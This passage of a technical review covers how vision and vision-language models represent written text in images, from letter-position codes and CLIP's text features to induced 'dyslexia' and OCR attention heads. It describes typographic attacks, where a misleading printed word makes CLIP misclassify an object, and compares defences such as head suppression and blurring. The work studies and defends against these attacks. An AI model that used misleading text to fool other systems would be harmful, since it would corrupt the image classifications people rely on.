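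The value $x_{\ell,p}$ is 1 if letter $\ell$ is at place $p$ in the word and 0 otherwise, and the weight $\beta_{\ell,p}$ measures how much the unit responds to that combination. FORM has an O in second place and an R in third, and FROM has the reverse, so units with different weights for these combinations respond differently to the two words. The formula fitted best when places were counted from both the beginning and the end of the word.

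Agrawal and Dehaene then traced how the network shifts from coding a letter's position in the picture to coding its position in the word. For each unit, they put its preferred letter at different positions in a string of non-preferred letters, such as "xoxx", and moved the string across the picture. In V1, every letter-selective unit responded to a fixed position in the picture. In the layer before the output, only 3% did, and 83% responded to a fixed position in the word.

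The middle layers relied on blank space. Some of their units responded to a letter with a gap on one side, a combination that Agrawal and Dehaene call a space bigram. An O with a gap to its left is normally the first letter of a word. When the researchers put spaces between the letters, as in "x o x", space-bigram units in V2 and V4 also fired for the middle O. Units in IT still distinguished the middle O from a first letter. IT units combine many inputs from V4, and the IT units that prefer middle letters receive inhibition from units that detect the edges of words.

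The resulting code is more precise at the ends of a word than in the middle, which may help to explain why people can easily read "Cmabrigde". It would also make a network likely to confuse "Pairs" with "Paris". Because the code represents letter positions relative to both the start and the end of a word, it could support an "-ing" detector. It is not known whether CLIP uses such a code. Agrawal and Dehaene trained their network on words against plain backgrounds, without captions to give them meaning. Their network is also convolutional, so it combines neighbouring areas of a picture differently from a vision transformer. They do not claim that it has a separate unit for each letter. A unit for "O" would probably fire for a ball too, so only the pattern across many units identifies a word.

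### Text features in CLIP's vision transformer

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) offer another way to look for units that handle writing. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the residual stream at each layer of a 12-layer CLIP model. Each SAE had 49,152 features to represent vectors of 768 numbers. At the first layer, even a single image patch typically activated 300 to 700 features, compared with 20 to 50 for a token in the language model GPT-2.

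Joseph and colleagues tested which features affect CLIP's output by setting one feature at a time to a very high value at every patch and measuring how the image's match with a list of 5,000 words changed. Their steerability score is close to 1 when the change moves all the probability to one word, and $n\cdot(1/n)^2 = 1/n$ when it spreads the probability evenly over $n$ words. Their threshold of 0.10 therefore corresponds to an even spread over about ten words.

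In the deeper layers, 10 to 15% of features passed this threshold. In one late layer, 1,322 of the 12,000 features tested passed, and about 100 of these moved nearly all the probability to a single word, such as "dragon". A similar share of ordinary neurons passed, but an SAE has many more features than the layer has neurons. A sample of a quarter of the features could steer CLIP towards about 550 of the 5,000 words, while a sample of a quarter of the neurons could steer it towards about 50.

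A feature that scores below the threshold can still matter, because it may work only together with other features, or the list may lack a word for what it represents. A high score does not prove that a feature has a single meaning, because a feature that promotes "carrot" and "organization" equally would also pass. Steerability also does not measure whether a feature handles text in images, since a feature for depicted dragons can score as highly as one for the written word "dragon".

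Joseph and colleagues found text-related features by adding a word to each picture in a set of ImageNet photographs and selecting the features whose average activation rose by at least 1. They then added features with directions similar to those of the selected features. This gave 495 features at the encoder's last layer, about 1% of the total. Because the comparison averages over pictures with many different words, it should favour features that respond to writing in general over those that respond to the meaning of one word. However, it cannot show whether a selected feature encodes the presence of text, its spelling or some of each.

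They then set these features to zero and measured accuracy on three public test sets for typographic attacks: RTA-100, PAINT and one named after its creator, Joanna Materzyńska. The table compares this accuracy, in percent, with that of Defense-Prefix, an earlier method that places a learned token before the class name in each caption and leaves the image encoder unchanged.

| Test set | No defence | Text features off | Defense-Prefix | Both methods |
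|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 | 66 | 72 | 73 | 73 |
| PAINT | 63 | 67 | 66 | 67 |
| Materzyńska | 54 | 79 | 83 | 88 |

Removing the features improved accuracy on all three sets and reduced accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures by only 0.7 percentage points. As a defence it was not clearly better than Defense-Prefix, which did slightly better on two of the three sets. Joseph and colleagues achieved the gain on the Materzyńska set by removing features at the last layer, without adding any information about the objects. CLIP's internal vectors must therefore already have contained enough information to identify the object in many of the pictures it had misclassified because of the written word.

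The evidence would be stronger with a control that removed 495 random features. Removing random features had almost no effect in two other tasks, but the paper reports no such control for the typographic test. It is also unclear whether the remaining errors occurred because the word erased some objects from the representation or because the SAE missed some of the features that carried the word.

### Inducing dyslexia in a vision-language model

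In *Inducing Dyslexia in Vision Language Models*, Honarmand, Sharma and colleagues (2025) searched a much larger model, Qwen2-VL with 72 billion parameters, for units that respond more strongly to writing than to other images. They borrowed their method from brain imaging. In people who can read, a part of the visual cortex called the visual word form area responds strongly to written words, and it is often less active in people with dyslexia. Neuroscientists locate this area by comparing responses to written words with those to scrambled words, faces and objects.

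Honarmand and colleagues showed the same kinds of picture to the model and calculated a t-statistic for each unit:

$$t=\frac{\bar r_{\text{words}}-\bar r_{\text{controls}}}{\text{standard error of the difference}}$$

A unit scores high if it responds consistently more to words than to the other three categories. The researchers ranked the units by this score and set a growing share of the top ones to zero. After each step, they showed the model pictures of letter strings and asked whether each was a real English word or an invented one. They stopped when accuracy fell below 65%, their threshold for dyslexia, which they had set at one standard deviation below the human average. By then they had zeroed 6.89% of the units they examined, which were in the language model's MLPs and not in the image encoder.

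The table shows how performance changed, relative to the intact model, on new letter strings and two other tests. One test used visual puzzles from Raven's Progressive Matrices. In the other, the model read a typed sentence and chose the matching picture. As a control, Honarmand and colleagues switched off the same number of randomly chosen units in the same layers.

| Test | Word-selective units off | Random units off |
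|---|---|---|
| Real or invented word, shown as an image | −32% | −21% |
| Visual puzzles | no significant change | −21% |
| Matching a typed sentence to a picture | +10% | −13% |

Damaging random units also made reading considerably worse, but it harmed performance on all the other tests too, whereas damaging word-selective units harmed only reading. Honarmand and colleagues had chosen the amount of damage to produce a reading problem, but they had not tuned it to preserve the other abilities. They found the same pattern in two more models, Molmo with 72 billion parameters and Pixtral with 12 billion, where reading fell and performance on the puzzles did not change significantly. The puzzle test had only twelve items, so it could have missed a small loss.

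The effect of switching off word-selective units also depended on where they were. Switching them off in the image encoder, the connector or the attention layers of the language model lowered scores on the puzzles faster than scores on reading. The image encoder may still have units specialised for writing, because the experiment covered only one kind of component in it, and the language model cannot solve visual puzzles without usable visual information.

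### What the damaged model could no longer do

The main task required the model to judge whether a string was a real word, which takes more than recognising its letters. In many of the published errors, the damaged model still copied the string correctly. It quoted "hus" but said it meant "husk", a type of edible corn, and it called "albust" a real English word. Other answers were blank or meaningless, but the examples suggest that the model often kept the spelling and lost the ability to connect it with its knowledge of English words.

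A second word test supports this interpretation. The damaged model became 8% less accurate on items that sound like other words, such as "beaf", but showed no significant loss on items with swapped letters, such as "golve". Honarmand and colleagues conclude that the model has a problem with the sounds of words, even though it has never processed sound. The match with human dyslexia is only partial, however. In the study that supplied these items, by Steven Luke and colleagues, dyslexic people did worse on both kinds, by 9% and 6% respectively. Luke and colleagues also drew the opposite conclusion about people, in a paper titled *Dyslexics exhibit an orthographic, not a phonological deficit in lexical decision*.

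The damaged model read better in Comic Sans and in OpenDyslexic, a font designed for dyslexic readers, than in Arial, and worse in the decorative font Papyrus. The intact model showed no significant differences between fonts. These results fit some font recommendations for dyslexic readers, but an impaired system may simply be less able to cope with unusual letter shapes.

To compare the model with the brain more directly, Honarmand and colleagues used its activations to predict brain scans of people watching videos. The most word-selective units predicted activity in the visual word form area better than random units did, but only in groups of up to about 1.25% of all units. In larger groups the advantage disappeared, possibly because similar units add little new information. They tested groups only up to 5% of units, so the result does not show that the full 6.89% they removed resembles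 the brain area.

The biggest gap is that Honarmand and colleagues did not test the damaged model on typed versions of the letter strings shown in images. The model could still use typed sentences to choose pictures, so its understanding of typed language was at least partly intact. But if it also failed to tell typed real words from invented ones, the units would belong to its general knowledge of vocabulary rather than to reading from images.

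### How merged and writing-only units fit together

Multimodal neurons appear to merge words with pictures, while word-selective units appear to keep them apart. Part of the conflict comes from the way researchers select the units. Suppose, as a simplification, that a unit's response is

$$r = aW + bC$$

where $W$ is 1 if the picture contains writing and $C$ is 1 if its subject is spiders, in words or in pictures. The spider neuron has a large $b$. Honarmand and colleagues compared words of many meanings with other kinds of picture, so they selected units with a large $a$. A unit could have both, and their comparison would not reveal it. A better test would show each unit the word "spider", a picture of a spider, and a word and a picture for some other subject.

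Different stages of reading also need different units. A network has to identify letters and their order before it can connect most words with their meanings, and a word and an object can share only the meaning. Wang and Ma's results fit this order, with clear differences in meaning appearing only at the end. In *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models*, Park, Chun and colleagues (2025) found that models gradually learn to understand the content of pictures from the start of training, while the ability to read text in them appears suddenly and much later.

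Depth alone does not separate the two kinds of unit, however. In CLIP, "-ing" detectors and the spider neuron are in the same late layer, and *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) distinguishes "lexical" from "semantic" attention heads. Both kinds of unit also occur in language models. Honarmand and colleagues found units there that respond more strongly to writing, and *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) describes neurons that fire for particular image content in a transformer originally trained only on text. Changing the activity of those neurons removed the corresponding concepts from the model's captions. A VLM may therefore process spelling and combine meanings in its image encoder, then repeat some of both in its language model.

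A unit that prefers writing may also respond to other things. *Prototypes of the Mind* (2026) looked for the images that best characterise different brain regions, and found many pictures of food for the human visual word form area. One possible reason is that food photographs can have dense textures and repeated shapes similar to those of letters. The images for a neighbouring word-selective region were more expected, and included clocks, stop signs and the fronts of buses. A supposed "text" feature in an artificial network could likewise respond to fine, regular patterns, so scrambled words are a useful control.

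Selective firing is also weak evidence that the network uses a neuron. Goh and colleagues tested this for some emotion neurons by raising their activity on a blank image, which increased the score of the matching emotion word. Switching off a single neuron is often less informative. According to Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, many neurons encode the same concept, so others can compensate for the loss. A neuron in CLIP's vision transformer also has almost no direct effect on the final image vector.

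They therefore measured what each neuron contributes through the attention heads in later layers. Each neuron's contribution was significant for fewer than 2% of images and often combined unrelated concepts, such as ships and cars. When they replaced these contributions with averages for all neurons in one late layer, accuracy on ImageNet was 29.6%. When they instead replaced the neurons' activations and let the rest of the network react, accuracy was 52.3%, because later components made up for part of the loss. The effect of a text-selective neuron on CLIP's answer thus depends largely on which attention heads pass on its output.

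## Removing written words from contrastive image encoders

If CLIP's image vector holds the apple and the word "iPod" as separate contributions, researchers should be able to delete the word and keep the apple. Joseph and colleagues tried this by switching off sparse features. Others have edited the finished image vector, the captions CLIP compares it with, and the attention heads that build it. These edits restore much of the accuracy CLIP loses to typographic attacks, but they have helped far less when the edited encoder is part of a VLM.

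### Projecting the finished vector

Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, first tested how CLIP's image encoder handles words without the text encoder. They printed class names on a white background and matched photographs to these images. The right name came first for 15.6% of photographs in Places365, a collection of scenes, and for 10.6% in ImageNet, where guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time. The image encoder therefore links a printed "playground" to photographs of playgrounds, though only loosely. They also matched pictures of real words and of random letter strings to typed versions, choosing from 20,000 candidates each time. CLIP found the right typed version for 76% of the real words and 62% of the random strings. Random strings have no meaning, so the encoder must represent letters at least partly independently of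 meaning.

To isolate that ability, they trained a matrix $W$ that projects CLIP's 512-dimensional image and caption vectors to shorter vectors, keeping some directions of the original space and discarding the rest.

The following invented example uses three vectors of two numbers each. The first number represents appearance and is positive for fruit and negative for music players. The second represents lettering and is positive for "iPod" and negative for "apple". All three vectors have length 1, so multiplying any two of them entry by entry and adding the results gives their cosine similarity.

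| | Vector | Similarity to the photo | Appearance only | Lettering only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of the labelled apple | (0.6, 0.8) | | | |
| Caption "apple" | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28 | 0.36 | −0.64 |
| Caption "iPod" | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.36 + 0.64 = 0.28 | −0.36 | 0.64 |

With both numbers, the photo matches "iPod" better than "apple". A projection that keeps only appearance makes "apple" the better match, and one that keeps only lettering makes "iPod" the better match by a larger margin than before. The projections fully separate appearance from lettering because the two directions are at right angles. If the label moved the photo's vector along (0.5, 0.87) instead, removing that direction would also remove part of the appearance, and the vector (1, 0) would keep only 87% of its length.

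Real vectors come without labelled axes, so Materzyńska and colleagues had to learn which directions to keep. Each training example had five parts: a photograph, its typed class name, a picture of an unrelated word, that word typed, and the photograph with the word printed on it. Half of the words were random strings. Three pairs share an object: the plain photo and its class name, the photo with the word and the class name, and the two versions of the photo. Three other pairs share a word: the picture of the word and the typed word, the photo with the word and the picture of the word, and the photo with the word and the typed word. For each pair they computed CLIP's usual training loss $L$, which is low when true pairs are more similar than mismatched ones. The "forget to spell" projection minimises

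$$L_{\text{forget}}=\sum_{\text{object pairs}}L\;-\sum_{\text{word pairs}}L\;+\;\gamma\,\lVert I-WW^{\top}\rVert$$

The "learn to spell" projection reverses the first two signs. Each final projection used all three kinds of pair it was meant to match and one kind it was meant to stop matching. The last term, which is zero when the rows of $W$ are orthonormal, stops $W$ from stretching the space, so training can do little except choose which directions to keep. Without this term, the "forget" projection's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photos fell to 13%.

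The table gives the percentage of correct matches for the original vectors and both projections.

| Task | CLIP, 512 dimensions | Learn to spell, 64 | Forget to spell, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo to class name | 56.7 | 0.2 | 50.4 |
| Photo with a printed word to class name | 33.0 | 0.1 | 40.6 |
| Picture of a real word to the typed word | 76.3 | 91.9 | 1.4 |
| Picture of a random string to the typed string | 61.9 | 88.2 | 0.1 |

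CLIP's ability to spell needs only an eighth of its dimensions. Another 64-dimensional projection, trained only to match pictures of words to typed words, recognised just 1% of the objects even though training did not penalise it for keeping information about them. The directions that are best for spelling therefore contain little information about objects.

The "forget" projection transferred to real handwriting, although it was trained only on digital text. On 180 photographs of household objects with misleading labels, it raised accuracy from 49.4% to 77.2%.

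In a second test, Materzyńska and colleagues used an image generator, VQGAN, to adjust a picture until its CLIP vector came close to that of a typed prompt. The generator adds whatever raises the similarity, so the pictures show what information a projection has kept. With the original vectors, the prompt "peas" produced both peas and the letters of the word. The researchers repeated the process for 1,000 real words and 1,000 random strings, then used a text-recognition program to look for the prompt's letters in the pictures. The program found them about 25 percentage points more often with the "learn" projection than with the original vectors, and about 30 points less often with the "forget" projection. For random strings, however, the "forget" projection still produced textures that looked like writing in no particular alphabet, so it may remove spelling more thoroughly than the information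 that writing is present.

The projection also removed more than writing. In *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, Azuma and Matsui (2023) tested the published version on ten ordinary image collections and found that it lowered average accuracy from 61.6% to 49.5%. On a collection of car models, accuracy fell from 58.7% to 40.3%. Materzyńska and colleagues trained the projection on ImageNet photographs, so it may have kept what distinguishes ImageNet's classes and discarded finer detail.

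### Changing the captions instead

Azuma and Matsui's method, Defense-Prefix, adds a token to the caption, as in "a photo of a [DP] dog", and trains only that token's vector. One part of the training loss rewards predicting the right class for photos with a misleading word. The other penalises any change in CLIP's probabilities for the same photos without the word.

With this prefix, accuracy rose from 46.8% to 64.5% on real photographs with misleading labels and from 34.6% to 44.2% on photos with digitally added words. On ordinary pictures, it fell by only 0.6 percentage points. The image vectors were identical with and without the prefix, so they must already have contained enough information to identify the object in the pictures that CLIP now classified correctly. This is direct evidence that written words often cause CLIP to misclassify an object without removing the information about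 it from the image vector. The result does not show how the encoder produced the two kinds of information, or whether different components handle them.

### Where the word reaches the class token

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) examined five open versions of CLIP to find those components. They printed a wrong class name at a random place on each picture in ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. At every layer, they trained two linear probes on the class token, one to identify the object and one to identify the printed name.

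The object probe improved gradually from layer to layer. The word probe did poorly through the first half of the network, then improved abruptly and was more than 99% accurate at the last layer in all five models. Attention layers tended to raise the accuracy of both probes, while MLPs tended to lower it.

The abrupt rise shows when information about the word reaches the class token in a form that a linear probe can detect. It does not show when the encoder first reads the word, because the probes were applied only to the class token. The patch tokens over the label could have encoded the whole word many layers earlier.

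Only attention heads can bring information from the patches to the class token, so Hufe and colleagues looked for heads that attend to writing. They added text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and gave each head $h$ a typographic attention score:

$$T_h=\sum_{x}\frac{\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{text patches}}A_{h,t}(x)}{\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{all patches}}A_{h,t}(x)}$$

Here $A_{h,t}(x)$ is how much the class token attends to patch $t$ of picture $x$ through head $h$. The score ignores the class token's attention to itself. For example, if a head puts 0.5 of its attention on the class token, 0.3 on text patches and 0.2 on other patches, the picture adds 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6 to the score. In the smallest model, a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the average. All were in the second half of the network, and the word probe improved sharply only after the first of them.

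The highest-scoring head in that model attended more to the patches when a picture contained text and otherwise kept more of its attention on the class token. It also attended more to the patches in some unedited pictures, where the researchers found watermarks and copyright tags, so it responds to natural writing as well as to the added labels. A linear classifier perfectly separated pictures with added labels from unedited ones, but it also classified many photos with natural writing as free of text, probably because it had learned the look of the added labels.

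### Switching off the heads

Hufe and colleagues then selected heads to remove. They tested the heads one at a time, starting with the highest score, and skipped any whose removal did not improve accuracy on pictures with misleading words. They stopped before accuracy on ordinary pictures had fallen by a full percentage point, or after ten skips in a row. They selected 8 heads in the smallest model and 24 to 29 in each of the others. They removed each head by setting its contribution to the class token to zero, leaving its contribution to the patch tokens unchanged.

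Removing the selected heads raised accuracy by 17 to 22 points on ImageNet-100 images with misleading names added, and changed it by less than 0.7 points in either direction on the ordinary version. Accuracy also rose by 9 to 31 points on three sets of real photographs with handwritten notes, which were not used to select the heads. The researchers repeated the procedure on a CLIP-based model for skin lesions. On one melanoma dataset, misleading text lowered the model's accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and removing the selected heads raised it to 81.4%.

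They also varied the heads' influence gradually. The formula below gives a share $\alpha$ of a head's attention to the class token and divides the rest among the patches in their original proportions:

$$A^{\alpha}=\Big[\;\alpha,\;\;(1-\alpha)\,\frac{A^{*}}{\lVert A^{*}\rVert}\;\Big]$$

$A^{*}$ is the list of attention values for the patches, and $\lVert A^{*}\rVert$ is their sum. Suppose a head originally gives 0.2 of its attention to the class token, 0.6 to the patches over a word and 0.2 to the other patches. The patch values sum to 0.8, so setting $\alpha = 0.6$ multiplies each of them by 0.4/0.8 = 0.5.

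| | Class token | Patches over the word | Other patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| α = 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| α = 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| α = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Increasing $\alpha$ made the selected heads attend less to the image patches and weakened the attacks, while decreasing it strengthened the attacks. (A figure caption in the paper reverses this, but the equation and main text agree.) This two-way effect is better evidence that the heads carry information about the written word than removing them alone would be. Although the formula also reduces attention to patches over the object, object accuracy recovers because the selected heads contribute little that CLIP needs to recognise objects.

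The edited models were also worse at reading. On photographs of single words, with a short list of possible answers, accuracy fell from 55.5% to 25.0% in the smallest model and from 74.8% to 54.5% in the largest. The removed heads therefore carry information about which word is present, but other heads must carry some of it too, since the largest model still picked the right word more than half the time.

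Simply blurring the writing in each picture worked better as a defence than removing attention heads. Hufe and colleagues found the writing with a text-recognition program and blurred it before giving the picture to CLIP, which shows how much accuracy CLIP could recover if the words were unreadable. The second-largest model's accuracy was 83.2% on ordinary pictures and 46.7% on pictures with misleading names written on them. Removing heads raised the lower figure to 68.8%, and blurring raised it to 79.6%. Across the five models, removing heads achieved between two thirds and nine tenths of the gain from blurring.

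### One dictionary for each head

An attention head that attends to a label may copy something other than the word, such as the colour of the paper. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* describes how researchers examined what each head passes on. They trained a separate sparse dictionary, similar to an SAE, on the output of every attention head in the last fifth of CLIP's layers. If several heads shared a dictionary, one feature could combine an object from one head with a letter string from another, which would make it hard to tell which head carries the writing.

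They then scored the features of each head in two ways. The clarity score is the average similarity between the $N$ pictures that activate a feature most:

$$\mathrm{CS}=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos(I_i,I_j)$$

The clarity score needs no labels or added text. A feature for Siamese cats scores high because its pictures look alike. A feature that fires for "Tamron" and "Tabor" scores low because those words can appear on very different things.

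The text attribution score uses pictures with text added at a known place. For each patch $j$, it measures how much more strongly a feature would fire if the head attended slightly more to that patch:

$$\text{attribution}_j=a_j\Big(g_j-\sum_k a_k\,g_k\Big)$$

The head's attention to patch $j$ is $a_j$, and $g_j$ measures how well the information the head copies from that patch matches the feature. Suppose a head gives 0.3 of its attention to a text patch with $g = 2$ and 0.7 to a fruit patch with $g = 0.5$. The attention-weighted average of $g$ is 0.95. Each patch's attribution is $a_j$ times the difference between $g_j$ and this average, which is 0.3 × 1.05 = 0.315 for the text and 0.7 × (−0.45) = −0.315 for the fruit. The method sets negative values to zero and calculates what share of the average attribution belongs to the text patches. Here the share is 100%, while a score based on attention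 alone would be 0.3.

In the late layers, heads with low clarity tended to have high text attribution. The researchers selected the heads with the most extreme values of either score and set $\alpha = 1$ for them, which made these heads ignore all patches. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five CLIP models. The last column covers pictures to which an image-editing model had added words, such as on neon signs, in speech balloons and on engraved plates. The "gated" versions switch heads off only for some pictures.

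| Method | Ordinary pictures | RTA-100 | Materzyńska | PAINT | Added signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 | 57.7 |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 70.1 |
| Dyslexify | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 | 71.4 |
| Low clarity | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 | 75.3 |
| High text attribution | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 | 76.7 |
| Low clarity, gated | 81.4 | 67.7 | 76.8 | 68.4 | 74.8 |
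| High text attribution, gated | 81.2 | 69.4 | 73.0 | 70.5 | 76.2 |

The new methods did best on average, but the comparison slightly understates the performance of Dyslexify, which had less data here than in its original tests. In those tests, Hufe and colleagues reported averages of 68.5% on RTA-100, 70.7% on the Materzyńska set and 72.2% on PAINT. The PAINT result is a little higher than any in the table, though that set has only 110 pictures.

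The researchers also ran a control that Joseph and colleagues did not report. For each model, they switched off twenty random sets of late heads, each the same size as the low-clarity set. On pictures with added signs, the average effect of the random sets ranged from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 8, depending on the model, while switching off the low-clarity heads gained 13 to 23 points. The low-clarity set beat the best random set in every model, though by only 0.2 points in the largest. Switching off random sets also did much more harm on ordinary pictures, with average losses of 4 to 12 points.

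Another test replaced the added words with scrambled characters. Text attribution ranked the heads in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.98 in the smallest model and 0.79 in a larger one. The score therefore finds heads that respond to the shapes of writing, readable or not. In the smallest model, plain borders also gave a fairly similar ranking, so some of its "text" heads may attend to the edges of pictures.

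The defence does not seem to depend on the learned features. A ranking that used no dictionary predicted the effect of removing each head at least as well as text attribution did. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), from the same research group, achieved similar gains with random directions instead of learned features. The separate dictionaries mattered more for the clarity score. With one shared dictionary, the score's correlation with the heads' measured effects fell from 0.71 to 0.49 in the smallest model and from 0.40 to 0.12 in the larger one.

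### A gate for unusually large outputs

Switching heads off for every picture can reduce accuracy on pictures without misleading text. In the largest CLIP model, removing the low-clarity heads cost 3.3 points on ordinary pictures. The researchers therefore added a gate that first measures the length $\varphi_i(x)$ of what head $i$ adds to the class token for picture $x$. The gate suppresses the head only if

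$$\frac{\varphi_i(x)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}>\theta$$

The mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ come from pictures without text, and the researchers tuned the threshold $\theta$ for each model. For example, with a mean of 2.0, a standard deviation of 0.4 and a threshold of 1, an output of 2.1 is 0.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the gate leaves the head on, while an output of 3.0 is 2.5 standard deviations above it, so the gate switches the head off.

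In the largest model, the gate reduced the loss on ordinary pictures from 3.3 to 0.4 points. It also weakened protection somewhat, most clearly on the Materzyńska set, where average accuracy with the low-clarity heads fell from 82.4% to 76.8%. The size of a head's output could also be used to detect writing in a picture.

The gate probably does not preserve the encoder's ability to read text when that is useful, because it is most likely to switch off the text heads when there is text to read. The researchers have not measured this loss. They warn that the heads they selected might not process heavily warped, handwritten or very faint text.

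### Separate processing or a separate last step

The recovery in accuracy shows that CLIP can recognise many objects without the attention heads that carry most of the information about writing. It does not show that the encoder processes words and objects separately before those heads. An encoder could analyse both in the same patches and layers, then use different heads to copy the results into the class token, and cutting the heads that copy words would still restore object accuracy.

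The edits act mainly where attention heads copy information to the class token. Hufe and colleagues changed only what heads write to that token, and the per-head dictionaries cover only the last fifth of the layers. These edits therefore don't show how earlier layers compute the information that the heads copy.

Other results suggest that some of the separation is deeper. CLIP can match random strings that name no object, and scrambled characters engage nearly the same heads as real words. Both results are consistent with a process that handles letter shapes before meaning. But the separation is incomplete, since the edited models still make some of the same errors. In one large CLIP model, Liu and colleagues' edit reduced the share of RTA-100 pictures that the model classified by the written word from 42% to 14%. Some of the remaining errors could come from heads that carry a meaning shared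 by word and object. The spider neuron shows that CLIP has such shared codes, and removing text heads would not eliminate them.

A better test is whether a probe can still decode the word from the patch tokens after an edit. If it can't, the edit has removed the word from the encoder and not just from its summary of the image. Dyslexify would probably fail this test because it leaves the patch tokens unchanged.

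### Edited encoders inside vision-language models

Most VLMs pass patch tokens to the language model. Hufe and colleagues warn that this might limit Dyslexify's usefulness in models such as LLaVA.

Liu and colleagues edited the image encoders of seven VLMs from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 families. Because these encoders often have no class token, the team set the selected heads' outputs to zero at every patch. On multiple-choice questions from RIO-Bench, which require the model to ignore misleading text in a picture, average accuracy rose by 0.01 to 1.7 percentage points.

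*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* reports similar results after training new dictionaries on the VLMs' own encoders. The table shows percent accuracy on the easiest set of questions with misleading text and on questions without it.

| Model | No misleading text | Misleading text | Misleading text, heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 94.6 | 49.9 | 52.3 |
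| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 94.9 | 74.1 | 75.8 |
| InternVL3.5, 8 billion | 95.3 | 63.6 | 63.7 |

Misleading text lowered Gemma 3's score by about 45 points, and the edit recovered about 2. In CLIP, added signs lowered the score by 24 points, and the corresponding edit recovered 19. Gemma's small gain may have little to do with writing, because in a separate run, switching off the same number of random heads worked just as well on the easy and medium questions. The selected heads did better only on the hardest questions, by about 0.9 points. In Qwen3-VL, the gain was too consistent to be chance, but it was only about 2 points. The method had no effect on InternVL3.5, where it also selected rather different heads when the researchers repeated the training.

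These edits did change the patch tokens, so the fact that Dyslexify leaves patches untouched cannot be the whole explanation. More likely, the language model can assemble the word from the patches itself. CLIP's class token depends on heads to bring it the word, but a patch over the label already contains part of the lettering, and its residual stream carries that information to the end of the encoder. Switching off a few late heads stops some of the copying between patches but leaves most of what each patch already holds.

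Removing the writing from the picture avoids this problem. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) locates text that is likely to affect the answer and replaces it in the pixels with unrelated words. It does this twice with different words and bases the final answer on whether the model's responses agree. Across four VLMs, the paper reports a recovery rate of 68 to 75%, presumably the share of misled answers the method corrected, and a harm rate of about 1% or less. The VLMs could evidently identify many of the objects once the misleading word was gone.

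It may also be possible to erase the word inside the encoder, at the patches that cover it. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, studied a few patch tokens in vision transformers that grow unusually large. These tokens lose the details of their own patch and store information about the whole picture instead. In a 12-layer CLIP model, fewer than ten neurons seemed to determine where they appear. Activating such neurons at the patches over a misleading word made those tokens lose their local content and improved robustness to typographic attacks by 43%. Like blurring, this method requires knowing where the writing is, but it acts around the middle of the network, before most of the word information reaches the class token, and it changes the patch tokens that a VLM would take as input.

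## Attention heads that carry image text into a model's answer

To answer with a word from a picture, a VLM needs attention heads that carry the word from the patch tokens to the end of the sequence. Researchers call these OCR heads, after optical character recognition, which is software that reads text in images. Switching them off might stop a VLM from reading a misleading label, which edits to its image encoder mostly failed to do. But the same heads might also copy typed text or help the model name objects, in which case switching them off would remove those abilities too. Studies disagree about how much these functions overlap.

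### Scoring heads by where they attend

The search for OCR heads began with a test for language models. In 2024 Wenhao Wu and colleagues hid a short fact, the needle, in a long typed text and asked a model about it. Each time the model produced a token of the answer, they checked which earlier token each head attended to most. If that token matched the one produced, they credited the head with copying it. A head that copied more than a tenth of the answer counted as a retrieval head.

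Baek, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?*, turned this test into pictures. They rendered the long text as 2 to 12 images and marked the patches that covered the answer, such as the digits of a passkey. A head earned credit for a token if the model produced it correctly while the head attended most to one of the marked patches. The OCR score of head $h$ is the share of the answer for which it earned credit:

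$$\text{OCR score}(h)=\frac{|g_h\cap k|}{|k|}$$

Here $k$ is the set of answer tokens and $g_h$ is the set credited to the head. For example, a head that attends most to the passkey's patches while the model writes three of the four digits scores 0.75. To count as an OCR head, a head had to score above 0.1 on average and in at least 10% of 1,200 test cases.

This rule is looser than the one for typed text. A retrieval head must attend to the exact token the model is producing, while an OCR head may attend to any part of the answer. That may be one reason why, on average, 91% more heads passed the threshold for image text than for typed text.

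Baek and colleagues compared the two kinds of head using the Jaccard similarity, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It was 0.347 in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL and 0.133 in the 8-billion-parameter InternVL2, and they conclude that OCR heads are clearly distinct from retrieval heads. However, sets of very different sizes cannot have a high Jaccard similarity. With 191 OCR heads and 100 retrieval heads, the average ratio in the study, the value could not exceed 100/191 = 0.52 even if every retrieval head were also an OCR head. At those sizes, 0.347 would mean that about 75 of the 100 retrieval heads were also OCR heads, and 0.133 would mean about 34.

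Another of their results suggests considerable overlap between retrieval heads and OCR heads. When Qwen2-VL reasoned step by step about text in pictures, its ten strongest retrieval heads had an average OCR score of 0.29, compared with 0.40 for its ten strongest OCR heads. The ten OCR heads had an average retrieval score of only 0.01. Many heads that copy typed text therefore seem to carry image text too, while the strongest OCR heads copy little typed text.

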